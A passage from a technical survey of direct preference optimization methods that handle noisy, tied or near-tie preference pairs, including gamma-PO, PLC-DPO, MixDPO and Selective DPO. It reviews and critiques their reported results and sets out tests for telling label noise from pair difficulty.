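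Another group of methods subtracts a target $c_i$ from the margin, giving the loss $-\log\sigma(m - c_i)$. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes gamma-PO, which sets this target from the model's own margins. It gives higher targets to pairs with wide margins, which increases their gradients, and lower targets to pairs with narrow margins. A penalty keeps the targets in a batch from differing too much.

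Sun and colleagues describe this as label smoothing that varies by pair, and lowering a target does reduce a pair's gradient weight, as smoothing does. (Their proof equates the values of the two losses instead of their gradients, which gives the opposite sign.) But the targets must be positive, so a close pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(c_i - m)$, which is never smaller than plain DPO's $\sigma(-m)$ at the same margin. The method therefore reduces the weight of close pairs relative to clear ones, but not relative to DPO. It also defines "close" by the model's margin, which starts at zero for every pair when the method is applied to DPO.

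Most of the published gamma-PO results are for SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 1.1 to 1.9 points for three models and by 5.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper also includes a baseline called rDPO, but the loss listed under that name is the label-smoothing loss, so it is unclear whether the baseline tests robust DPO's correction.

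Khorasani and colleagues proposed a more elaborate version in September 2026. Each preference strength $k$ in their HelpSteer3 data, from 1 to 3, has a fixed target $a_k$. They also estimate a scale $q$ for each prompt, between 0.5 and 2, which is meant to be larger when preferences on that prompt are less certain. Their main loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m - a_k}{q}\right)$$

A larger $q$ makes the loss less sensitive to the pair without changing the target. Another version divides only the margin by $q$, so a larger $q$ also raises the margin needed to reach the target.

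Most prompts have only one pair, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that one comparison cannot determine a prompt's scale. They therefore train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and use each model to compute margins on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns to predict the scale from prompt features. They caution that the predicted scale may reflect difficulty or the auxiliary models' errors as well as disagreement among annotators. Variation in response length alone can also make a prompt look noisier, so one version divides each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the response.

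They compared these losses with several earlier ones on HelpSteer3, using a Skywork reward model as judge. The table gives win rates against plain DPO on 800 prompts.

| Loss | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels (MMPO) | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| Dynamic targets (gamma-PO) | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| Target from preference strength | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Target and prompt scale | 55.9% | 55.8% |
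| Per-token margin and target | not reported | 56.6% |
| Per-token margin, target and prompt scale | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. For the 8B model, the prompt scale added one point without length normalization and almost nine with it, so the two seem to work best together. MMPO and gamma-PO did no better than plain DPO on that model. Khorasani and colleagues ran each method once and did not fully retune the earlier ones. HelpSteer3 may also be a poor dataset for detecting a benefit from noise correction, because its annotators rarely contradict each other even on slight preferences.

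### A third outcome for ties

The methods so far keep the Bradley-Terry model, in which one response always wins. Chen and colleagues replace it with two older models that also give ties a probability. In the Rao-Kupper model, a response has to lead by some threshold $\alpha > 0$ to be likely to win:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

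With $\alpha = \log 3$, two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' chances of winning, without using a threshold.

The dataset marks each pair as a win or a tie, and the loss is the negative log-probability of that outcome. Under Rao-Kupper, a tie's pull is $\sigma(\alpha - m) - \sigma(\alpha + m)$, which is zero at a margin of 0, −0.37 at a margin of 1 and −0.67 at a margin of 2. A tied pair therefore pushes the model away from preferring either response, more strongly as the preference grows. A soft label of 0.5 has a similar but weaker effect, with pulls of −0.23 and −0.38 at margins of 1 and 2.

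This fits an evenly split pair well. Chen and colleagues found that adding ties hurt plain DPO but not these losses. But someone must decide which pairs are ties. A pair that 55% of people would judge the same way has a best margin of 0.2, and marking it as a tie erases that small preference.

### PLC-DPO

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, needs no tie labels or scores. It treats each pair as partly clean, partly flipped and partly tied, and estimates the shares from the implicit margin during training:

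1. Standardize the margin as $z = (m - \mu)/s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of margins in recent batches.
2. Score each state:

$$\text{clean: } \log\pi_c + \frac{z}{T_d}, \qquad \text{flip: } \log\pi_f - \frac{z}{T_d}, \qquad \text{tie: } \log\pi_t - \frac{|z|}{T_t}$$

3. Convert the scores with a softmax into weights $q_c$, $q_f$ and $q_t$ that add up to 1.
4. Mix three losses using these weights:

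$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = q_c\,\ell(m) + q_f\,\ell(-m) + q_t\log\big(1 + e^{|m|}\big)$$

5. Blend the mixture with the plain DPO loss.

The clean loss is ordinary DPO, and the flip loss is DPO with the label reversed. The tie loss is the larger of the two, so it pulls the margin toward zero from either side. The constants $\pi$ are starting weights for the three states, and $T_d$ and $T_t$ control how sharply the weights respond to the margin.

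In the last step, the mixture gets no weight for the first 7% of training and at most 85% after that. Its weight also depends on how unequal the three shares are, and if they are equal, the pair gets plain DPO. Each update treats the weights as constants, so the model can't lower its loss by reassigning a pair within that update.

To see where a near-tie ends up, suppose margins currently average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The paper does not list the starting weights, so this example assumes they are equal and uses the paper's default values of 0.55 for $T_d$ and 1.15 for $T_t$.

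| Implicit margin | $z$ | Clean | Flip | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Because $z$ measures the margin relative to the average pair, the method treats the near-tie with a margin of 0.1 mainly as a flipped label, even though the model slightly agrees with that label. The tie weight peaks at the average margin, where, in this example, the method falls back on plain DPO. Luo and colleagues avoid this in their own method by dividing margins by the spread of the margins without subtracting the mean.

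Measurements by Cho and colleagues are consistent with this. They applied a model trained on ordinary UltraFeedback to a version of the data in which 30% of the pairs were exact ties with random labels. The average flip weight was 0.194 on the ties and 0.127 on the other pairs. The average tie weight differed much less, at 0.094 and 0.084. The clean weight still averaged 0.71 on the ties, so the method gave most of the weight to treating their random labels as correct.

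Even so, PLC-DPO performed well when Cho and colleagues trained models on such data. They compared it with plain DPO and with RE-PO, which allows for flipped labels but not ties. The figures are average win rates against plain DPO trained on the same pairs.

| Share of exact ties | PLC-DPO | PLC-DPO's lead over plain DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3% | 8.3 points | 46.8% |
| 5% | 60.7% | 10.7 points | 45.1% |
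| 10% | 59.7% | 9.7 points | 44.9% |
| 20% | 64.4% | 14.4 points | 51.3% |
| 30% | 68.5% | 18.5 points | 51.6% |

PLC-DPO's lead over RE-PO grew from 11.5 points with no added ties to 16.9 points at 30% added ties, though not at every step. Most of the lead therefore does not come from the added ties.

### Do flips matter more than ties?

Cho and colleagues also removed parts of PLC-DPO one at a time and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback without added noise. The table shows the average win rate against plain DPO on four sets of prompts.

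| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.97% |
| No tie state | 57.56% |
| No running standardization | 57.52% |
| Down-weighting only, no flip or tie loss | 53.42% |
| No flip state | 51.62% |
| No warm-up or confidence weighting | 48.93% |

Removing the flip state lowered the score by 7.4 points, while removing the tie state lowered it by 1.4. The first drop is large, but the second could be chance, since one of the four sets has only 80 prompts, and PLC-DPO's score on it had a standard deviation of 7 points across three training runs in a separate test.

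The gradient gives a reason to expect reversed labels to do more harm than arbitrary ones, because a flip on a clear pair changes the average pull far more than a flip on a near-tie. The ablation supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the flip state can also handle ties. If a pair is treated as half clean and half flipped, the mixed pull is $\tfrac12 - \sigma(m)$, which draws the margin to zero just as a soft label of 0.5 would. Removing the tie state therefore leaves much of the treatment of ties in place. A better test would train the version without a tie state on the data with 30% exact ties, but Cho and colleagues report no such run.

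### Letting a model correct its own labels

A method that uses the model's margin to decide whether a label is wrong can reinforce the model's mistakes. If a label is correct but the margin favors the other response, PLC-DPO gives the pair a high flip weight, and the flip loss pushes the margin further in the wrong direction. This raises the flip weight on the next pass. The effect does little harm on a true tie, where it replaces one arbitrary choice with another, but it reverses a correct label when the model has not learned the pair yet.

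The warm-up and the confidence weighting are meant to limit this, and without them PLC-DPO did slightly worse than plain DPO. Cho and colleagues also checked whether high flip weights landed on wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unmodified one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On 8,000 pairs outside the training data, the flip weight also predicted fairly well whether a separate reward model disagreed with the label. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised the average win rate on the noisy data from 71.0% to 73.6%.

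The check failed when the flipped labels were all on hard pairs. With 5% of labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.07 on the flipped pairs and 0.28 on the others, so the method treated the wrong labels as more reliable than the rest. Flipped pairs had the higher flip weight only 29% of the time at that rate, 49% at a flip rate of 20% and 59% at 30%. The model may have already ranked those pairs against their original labels, so that flipping made the labels agree with it, and this kind of test can't detect an error that the model shares with its labels.

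In their flipped-label experiment, Luo and colleagues also tested PLC-DPO and their own method, RW-DPO. RW-DPO gives each pair a weight of exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough. A near-tie whose label the model contradicts only mildly therefore trains as in plain DPO. The table shows win rates against a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels, and how much of each method's correction fell on pairs whose labels were flipped.

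| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate | PLC-DPO correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO correction on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 51% |

PLC-DPO spread its correction across pairs as if at random, yet it did as well as the more accurate method. Its success here can't have come from finding the wrong labels, and the actual cause is unclear. Holding all margins down doesn't seem to explain it, because cDPO does that too and did much worse. The smaller model and dataset may have made the margins less informative than in the original tests.

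For near-ties, no method of this kind can do much better. Luo and colleagues ask how well anyone could tell from a single label whether it had been flipped, even knowing the true reward difference $d$. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

That is 5% for a difference of 3 and 45% for a difference of 0.2. To classify every label in a dataset of $n$ pairs correctly, the differences would have to be at least about $\log n$, which is about 11 for a dataset the size of UltraFeedback. A loss can reduce a near-tie's influence, but it cannot be used to determine whether that label is wrong.

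### MixDPO: imitating the chosen response

MixDPO, by Pang and colleagues, stops comparing the two responses in a close pair altogether. Having found that DPO did worst on the closest pairs, they train on those pairs with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. For a gap threshold $\tau$, the loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(m) & \text{if the score gap is at least } \tau \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) & \text{if it is smaller} \end{cases}$$

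where $T$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response. Training has two stages. DPO comes first, on the clearer pairs sorted from the widest gap to the narrowest, and SFT on the close pairs follows. SFT never pushes a response down, so it avoids the usual cause of likelihood displacement.

On UltraFeedback, MixDPO's default threshold of 0.5 sends 7,387 pairs, apparently all exact ties, to the SFT stage. Their labels are arbitrary, but that matters less for SFT than for DPO because either of two good answers is reasonable to imitate. However, two bad answers can also tie, and MixDPO does not check the quality of the answers.

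The results for two models are mixed.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, LC | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.14% | 4.72% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.67% | 6.71% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO more than doubled Llama's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered its Arena-Hard score by almost four points. Pang and colleagues say the method is better on all three benchmarks, which is true for Mistral but not for Llama.

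The gain also depends heavily on the threshold. With Llama, raising the threshold moved more pairs from DPO to SFT and made the model much worse.

| Threshold | Pairs trained with SFT | LC win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| 1 | 18,653 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.80% | 2.61% |
| Model before training | – | 3.73% | 10.19% |

At 1.5, half the data went to SFT and the raw win rate fell below that of the untrained model. UltraFeedback's chosen responses are apparently poor examples to copy in bulk. When Pang and colleagues used SFT on all of them without DPO, the LC win rate was 0.27% for one model and 2.86% for the other. MixDPO runs SFT after DPO, so a long SFT stage can also undo what the model learned from DPO.

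Sorting the pairs may account for much of the improvement in the raw win rate. In an ablation, Pang and colleagues compared the full method with a version that sorts the pairs and runs the same DPO stage but skips SFT on the close pairs. They write that this SFT clearly raised the LC win rate without "substantially compromising" the raw one, which suggests that most of the raw gain came before SFT. They also say that SFT counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers. Part of the LC gain may therefore come from shorter answers rather than from anything the model learns from the tied pairs.

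A robustness test supports the same conclusion. Pang and colleagues swapped the closest 10% of pairs with the next-closest 10%, so that DPO trained on the ties and SFT on slightly clearer pairs. The raw win rate stayed high at 30.3%, but the LC win rate fell to 8.7%, just below plain DPO's. They present this as evidence that the method tolerates errors in the scores, but a fairly small error in the ranking removed the whole LC advantage. Because the swap changed both stages at once, the test doesn't show whether the drop came from using DPO on ties or SFT on the other pairs.

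## Whether close pairs are noisy or only difficult

The methods described so far discard near-ties or trust them less because their labels are unreliable. Some researchers instead seek out pairs that are hard to tell apart, because they think a model has the most to learn from them. Whether this works depends on why a pair is hard. Its label may be arbitrary or wrong, or it may be right but reflect a difference the model hasn't learned yet.

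### What a close comparison reveals

Statistics offers a good argument for close pairs. Suppose each label is a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model. Let $d$ be the true reward difference, so response 1 wins with probability $p = \sigma(d)$, and let $y$ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. The derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to $d$ is $y - p$, and the Fisher information is the variance of that derivative:

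$$I(d) = p(1-p)$$

This is largest at a tie. With $n$ labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$.

| Chance that response 1 wins | True difference | Information per label | Standard error after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.2475 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.0475 | 0.46 |

When the better response wins 95% of the time, it takes about 530 labels to estimate the score gap as precisely as 100 labels do for a pair split 50/50. This is because the estimate depends on how often the worse response wins, and on a clear pair that rarely happens.

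The same quantity, $p(1-p)$, is the variance of a pair's contribution to the DPO gradient. The two roles are compatible because estimating the size of a reward difference is a different task from moving a model in the right direction. After 100 labels on the 55% pair, the estimate is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, so even its sign is in doubt. The estimate for the 95% pair is less precise but more than six standard errors from zero. DPO uses a label only as a direction, so the 95% pair is more reliable for training.

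The argument also changes when the goal is to learn something that applies to other pairs. Suppose the reward is a single feature times an unknown weight $w$, and two responses differ by $x$ in that feature. The information about $w$ is then $x^2\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the better response wins. For a given $w$, this is zero at an exact tie and largest at a reward difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A pair whose better response wins 55% of the time gives about one forty-fourth of that maximum.

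A tie can be very informative when the answers differ in several features. If one answer is more accurate, the other is friendlier and people split evenly, their votes show how much accuracy they would give up for friendliness. A tie between two almost identical answers doesn't show this. So the statistical case for close pairs is strongest when the responses differ a lot and many people have voted on them.

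Active-learning methods, which choose the comparisons to send to annotators, favor uncertain pairs because a label the model could have predicted adds little. But these methods collect one or more new labels after choosing a pair, whereas a DPO dataset's labels are already fixed. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) add in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* that choosing comparisons one at a time requires immediate and reliable answers. With such answers, a sorting procedure can rank eight responses in at most 17 comparisons, while drawing pairs at random takes about 110 draws on average to cover all 28 pairs.

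Uncertainty about a label is not the same as a chance to learn. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for small margins partly from entropy, which measures how unpredictable a label is. It is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and 0.29 bits for a 95% one. But a 50% prediction can arise in two ways:

- Half of the models that fit the existing data predict a 95% chance for response 1, and half predict 5%. A new label favors one group over the other and supplies about 0.71 bits of information about which is right.
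- Every model that fits the data predicts 50%, because people really do split evenly. The label is just as unpredictable, but it supplies no information about which model is right.

The first pair is difficult and the second is noisy, and a single prediction cannot tell them apart.

### Removing the pairs with the highest validation loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some preference pairs are correctly labeled but too difficult for the model, and that training on them does harm. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset into random halves, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute each model's DPO loss on the other half. They do this for three different splits, so each pair has losses from three models that did not train on it. The pair's validation loss is the average of the three.

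Gao and colleagues recorded when each of 300 held-out pairs became "learned", meaning that its implicit margin rose above 0.4 and stayed there. The order was much the same across four models and ten runs of each, and it correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with validation loss. They interpret this as a sign that some pairs are inherently difficult. But a pair with a reversed label would also be learned late in every run, so a stable order does not rule out label noise.

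Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest validation loss, from easiest to hardest.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, all pairs | Mistral-7B, easiest half | Llama-3-8B, all pairs | Llama-3-8B, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, LC | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
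| GSM8K (math) | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The chat scores for training on all pairs come from another paper, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gain. But Gao and colleagues also compared the two approaches with the same settings on four models and two datasets, and training on the easier pairs gave better results each time. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

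In the last row, filtering cut Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by half. Math problems are common among the hard pairs that the filter removes. Gao and colleagues also blame the answer format, because the model often wrote a correct answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%.

These results are only indirectly about near-ties. A pair with an implicit margin of zero has a loss of 0.69, while one with a margin of −3 has a loss of 3.05, so the hardest pairs are those on which models trained on other data favor the rejected response, and near-ties fall somewhere in the middle. Gao and colleagues also compared validation loss with score gaps from GPT-4 and ArmoRM. Hard pairs had somewhat more negative gaps, but the distributions for easy, medium and hard pairs overlapped heavily,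 so a score-gap threshold would remove quite different pairs than a validation-loss threshold would.

### Wrong labels or a model that is too small

To find out whether the hard pairs were mislabeled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a 7,000-pair Argilla dataset and trained Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. They conclude that label noise is not the main cause of the drop.

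That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment only rules out that most of the labels were backwards. If 30% of the labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong, and if the labels were arbitrary, reversing them would change nothing. Gao and colleagues also tried reversing only the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM disputed, which raised the LC win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. This is a better test for backwards labels, but reversing labels this way cannot fix a tie or a wrong label that ArmoRM agrees with.

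Their evidence for limited capacity comes from training Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on pairs sorted from easy to hard. They fitted a curve to the win rates and found that adding harder pairs stopped helping after 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B. Larger models can apparently use pairs that smaller ones can't.

Limited capacity would produce this pattern, but so could wrong labels, because each model size had its own ranking. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong. A larger model might place nearly all of them in the last 19% of its ranking, while a smaller one might mix them with correct labels across the last 36%. The larger model's best stopping point would then come later even if wrong labels caused all the damage. Using one ranking for all three sizes would have ruled out this explanation.

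The examples in the paper's appendix suggest that both explanations are partly right. Near the point where Mistral's performance began to decline, the pairs shown have correct labels and need specific skills, such as adding 62,944,725 to 438,869,736,559,012 or translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some labels at the end of the ranking are wrong. In one of these pairs, the prompt asks only for punctuation. The rejected response punctuates the phrase, while the chosen one adds a long advertisement for the ferry route the phrase mentions.

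### Three methods that favor a small margin

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, look for pairs with a large score gap and a small margin under the model. Their measure, alignment potential, is

$$M_{AP} = |r(y_w) - r(y_l)| - |\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)|$$

where $r$ is the score from a reward model and $\hat r$ comes from the model about to train. Because DPO's implicit margins all start at zero, they use the implicit reward from SimPO instead, which is $\beta$ times a response's average log-probability per token. A pair ranks high if the reward model clearly prefers one response and the language model finds the two about equally likely.

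The labels come from ArmoRM, and requiring a wide gap makes them more reliable than average. Using absolute values also keeps some mislabeled pairs from ranking high. In one training pair, ArmoRM scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model favored the right answer by 5.5. A signed version of the measure would give this pair 11.7, nearly seven times that version's average, and rank it near the top. With absolute values the pair gets 0.7, below the average of 1.3. When GPT-4 rechecked the top tenth of pairs under each version, it agreed with ArmoRM noticeably more often on those chosen with absolute values.

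With SimPO, training on the best 40% of pairs by this measure beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points in LC win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 6.2 for Gemma-2-9B. In a later experiment with DPO, Huang and colleagues had the models write new prompts and responses, then added 10,000 of the resulting pairs to the training data. Choosing those pairs by alignment potential instead of by score gap alone raised the LC win rate by 2.9 points for Llama and 0.6 for Gemma.

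Huang and colleagues also prove that choosing the pairs with the largest difference between target and current margin more than halves the number of training steps. The proof assumes that the loss contains the exact preference probabilities, so there is no label noise. Even without label noise, the rule ranks a true tie last if the model already treats it as a tie, because the target and current margins are both zero. The theory supports training on pairs the model has not yet learned, and near-ties are seldom among them.

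Qi and colleagues use the score gap only with the labels supplied in each dataset. They compute the implicit margin of every pair with a separate Llama-3 model already trained with DPO, keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest values, and train Tulu3-Llama3.1-8B on them. The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 2.6% before this training.

| Dataset | Random 10% | Lowest implicit margins, 10% | Gao and colleagues' method, 10% | All pairs |
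|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

The gain over random selection is about one point on each dataset. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so no single comparison is convincing, though all four favor the method. The poor results from the easiest pairs do not contradict the earlier results, because Gao and colleagues kept half the data and warn that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples.

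Qi and colleagues justify the method by noting that a pair's gradient weight, $\sigma(-m)$, is largest at a margin of zero if negative margins are excluded. But they rank pairs by signed margin without excluding the negative ones, so pairs where the selecting model scores the rejected response above the chosen one come first. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' reward models scored the rejected response higher in about a quarter of the pairs they had been trained on. At a similar rate, the lowest 10% would all have negative margins. The weight also comes from the selecting model, not the model they train, in which every pair starts with a weight of one half.

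In the earlier UltraFeedback experiment by Deng and colleagues, training on pairs where Skywork scored the rejected response above the chosen one gave far worse results than training on random pairs. The difference from pairs with low implicit margins may lie in which score conflicts with the label. Implicit margins correlate only weakly with an external reward model's gaps, so a low implicit margin is much weaker evidence of a wrong label than a strongly negative gap from a good reward model.

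Mohsin and colleagues deliberately include pairs with small score gaps in their method, Continuous-Utility DPO. A judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, scores solutions to math problems from 0 to 1. Training first teaches the model to choose a suitable strategy, such as working backwards, and then to carry it out well. The second phase includes pairs with gaps below 0.15 so that the model has to learn small differences in execution. These make up 25% of that phase's pairs according to the paper's main text and 42.9% according to an appendix.

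The judge is not precise enough for gaps this small. When it scored 200 solutions five times each, repeat scores of the same solution had a standard deviation of 0.087. By the paper's rule, a gap must exceed about 0.34 to show reliably which solution is better. By the earlier flip formula, the judge would mislabel 11% of pairs with a true gap of 0.15 and 34% of pairs with a true gap of 0.05, before counting any bias. The method also keeps a revised solution only if its score rises, and some of those rises will be due to chance.

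Many of the pairs may not isolate execution either. About 74% of the second-phase pairs compare two original solutions, and the method generates only one original solution per strategy, so the two solutions in each of these pairs must follow different strategies.

The complete method raised the accuracy of an 8B DeepSeek-R1 model on DeepMath from 64.2% to 69.8%, with 3.7 points of the gain coming in the second phase. Ordinary DPO reached 65.3%. No experiment left out the pairs with small gaps, so it is unknown whether they helped.

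### Combining the score gap with the implicit margin

The score gap and the implicit margin measure different things about a pair, and they are more useful together than alone. Because they correlate only weakly, all four combinations of high and low values should be common. Deng and colleagues found that implicit margins from 1B and 3B Llama models correlated strongly with each other, so a small model may be good enough to sort the data. That model should not have been trained on the pairs it sorts, because training on a label raises the margin in that label's favor.

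| Score gap | Implicit margin | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Probably a near-tie. The scorer and the model may also both be missing a real difference. |
| Small | Large | The model has a preference that the scores don't support. It may have learned a habit, such as favoring length, or it may be right and the scorer too coarse. |
| Large | Small | The label is probably right and the model has not learned the difference. This is the best kind of pair for training, unless the scorer's bias produced the gap. |
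| Large | Large, same direction | The model has already learned this preference, and the pair has little left to teach. |
| Large | Large, opposite direction | The model or the label is badly wrong, so the pair is worth checking. |

A small implicit margin can also hide a preference that the reference model already had, as in the earlier example about Australia's capital. Huang and colleagues' measure compares the probabilities themselves, so it would show that preference. It is the better choice for finding pairs that a model cannot yet tell apart.

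*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses the change in a margin instead of a single value. It subtracts the rejected response's log-probability from the chosen response's, both before and after training a trial model on the whole dataset. If this margin starts below zero and falls further, the pair is discarded as noise. This is sensible because a difficult pair should move toward its label once the model trains on it, while a wrong label has to compete with all the correct ones. But total log-probability favors short responses, so the margin can easily start below zero when the chosen response is long. A correct label that the model is too small to learn could also fail the test.

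Ru and colleagues also aim to keep fewer of the pairs whose difference stays small, which they regard as ambiguous, but their printed formula keeps those pairs most often. Their full method raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.4 points on average, but it also changes the batches and the loss.

### Telling noise from difficulty

Four kinds of test can show why a group of pairs is hard. The table lists the result each test would give if most pairs in the group were of one type.

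| Test | Arbitrary labels | Reversed labels | Correct labels, difficult pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge relabels the pairs | Agrees about half the time | Usually disagrees | Usually agrees |
| Several annotators vote | Votes split evenly | Most votes go against the label | Most careful votes support the label |
| A program checks the answers | Both are right or both are wrong | The rejected answer is right | The chosen answer is right |
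| A larger model trains on the pairs | Little or no gain | Gets worse | Gains more than a small model |

Relabeling is the easiest to run on a large dataset. When GPT-4 relabeled the pairs from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the results matched the first two columns, with agreement near one half at gaps around zero and mostly disagreement at the most negative gaps. The judge's own mistakes on hard pairs also pull the agreement rate toward one half. If a judge is right on 80% of a group and agrees with 56% of its labels, then about 60% of the labels are right, provided the judge's errors are independent of the labels' errors. If the new judge shares the old one's bias toward long answers, it will confirm the same wrong labels.

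Settling a single close pair can take about 270 votes, as shown earlier, but testing whether a group of pairs consists mostly of ties takes far fewer votes per pair. Suppose two people judge each of 500 hard pairs. They will agree on about 50% of pairs if every pair is a tie, and on about 82% if each person has a 90% chance of picking the better response. The standard error is only about two percentage points, so these two cases are easy to distinguish. An intermediate result is harder to interpret. Agreement of 58% could mean that opinion splits 70 to 30 on every pair, or that a quarter of the pairs split 90 to 10 and the rest are ties. Collecting more votes on some of the pairs would help to distinguish these possibilities.

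For hard technical questions, the annotators also need the relevant skill. People who can't follow a proof will split evenly on which of two proofs is valid, so their votes would make a difficult pair look like a tie.

Checkable answers avoid this problem. In the earlier pen example, we can calculate whether 172 or 162 is right without taking a vote. The wrong label that Huang and colleagues found could be identified the same way, because the question had a definite answer. A program can check thousands of math or code pairs like this, but it cannot judge café names. It can also miss a real difference between two solutions with the same correct answer, since one may explain it better.

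Testing a larger model helps separate noise from difficulty only if nothing else changes with model size. The experiment by Gao and colleagues would be more informative with a fixed set of hard pairs whose labels a program had verified. If those pairs still harmed a 3B model and helped a 14B one, wrong labels could not be the reason. Training again on the same pairs with a known share of the labels reversed would then show how much damage label noise does.
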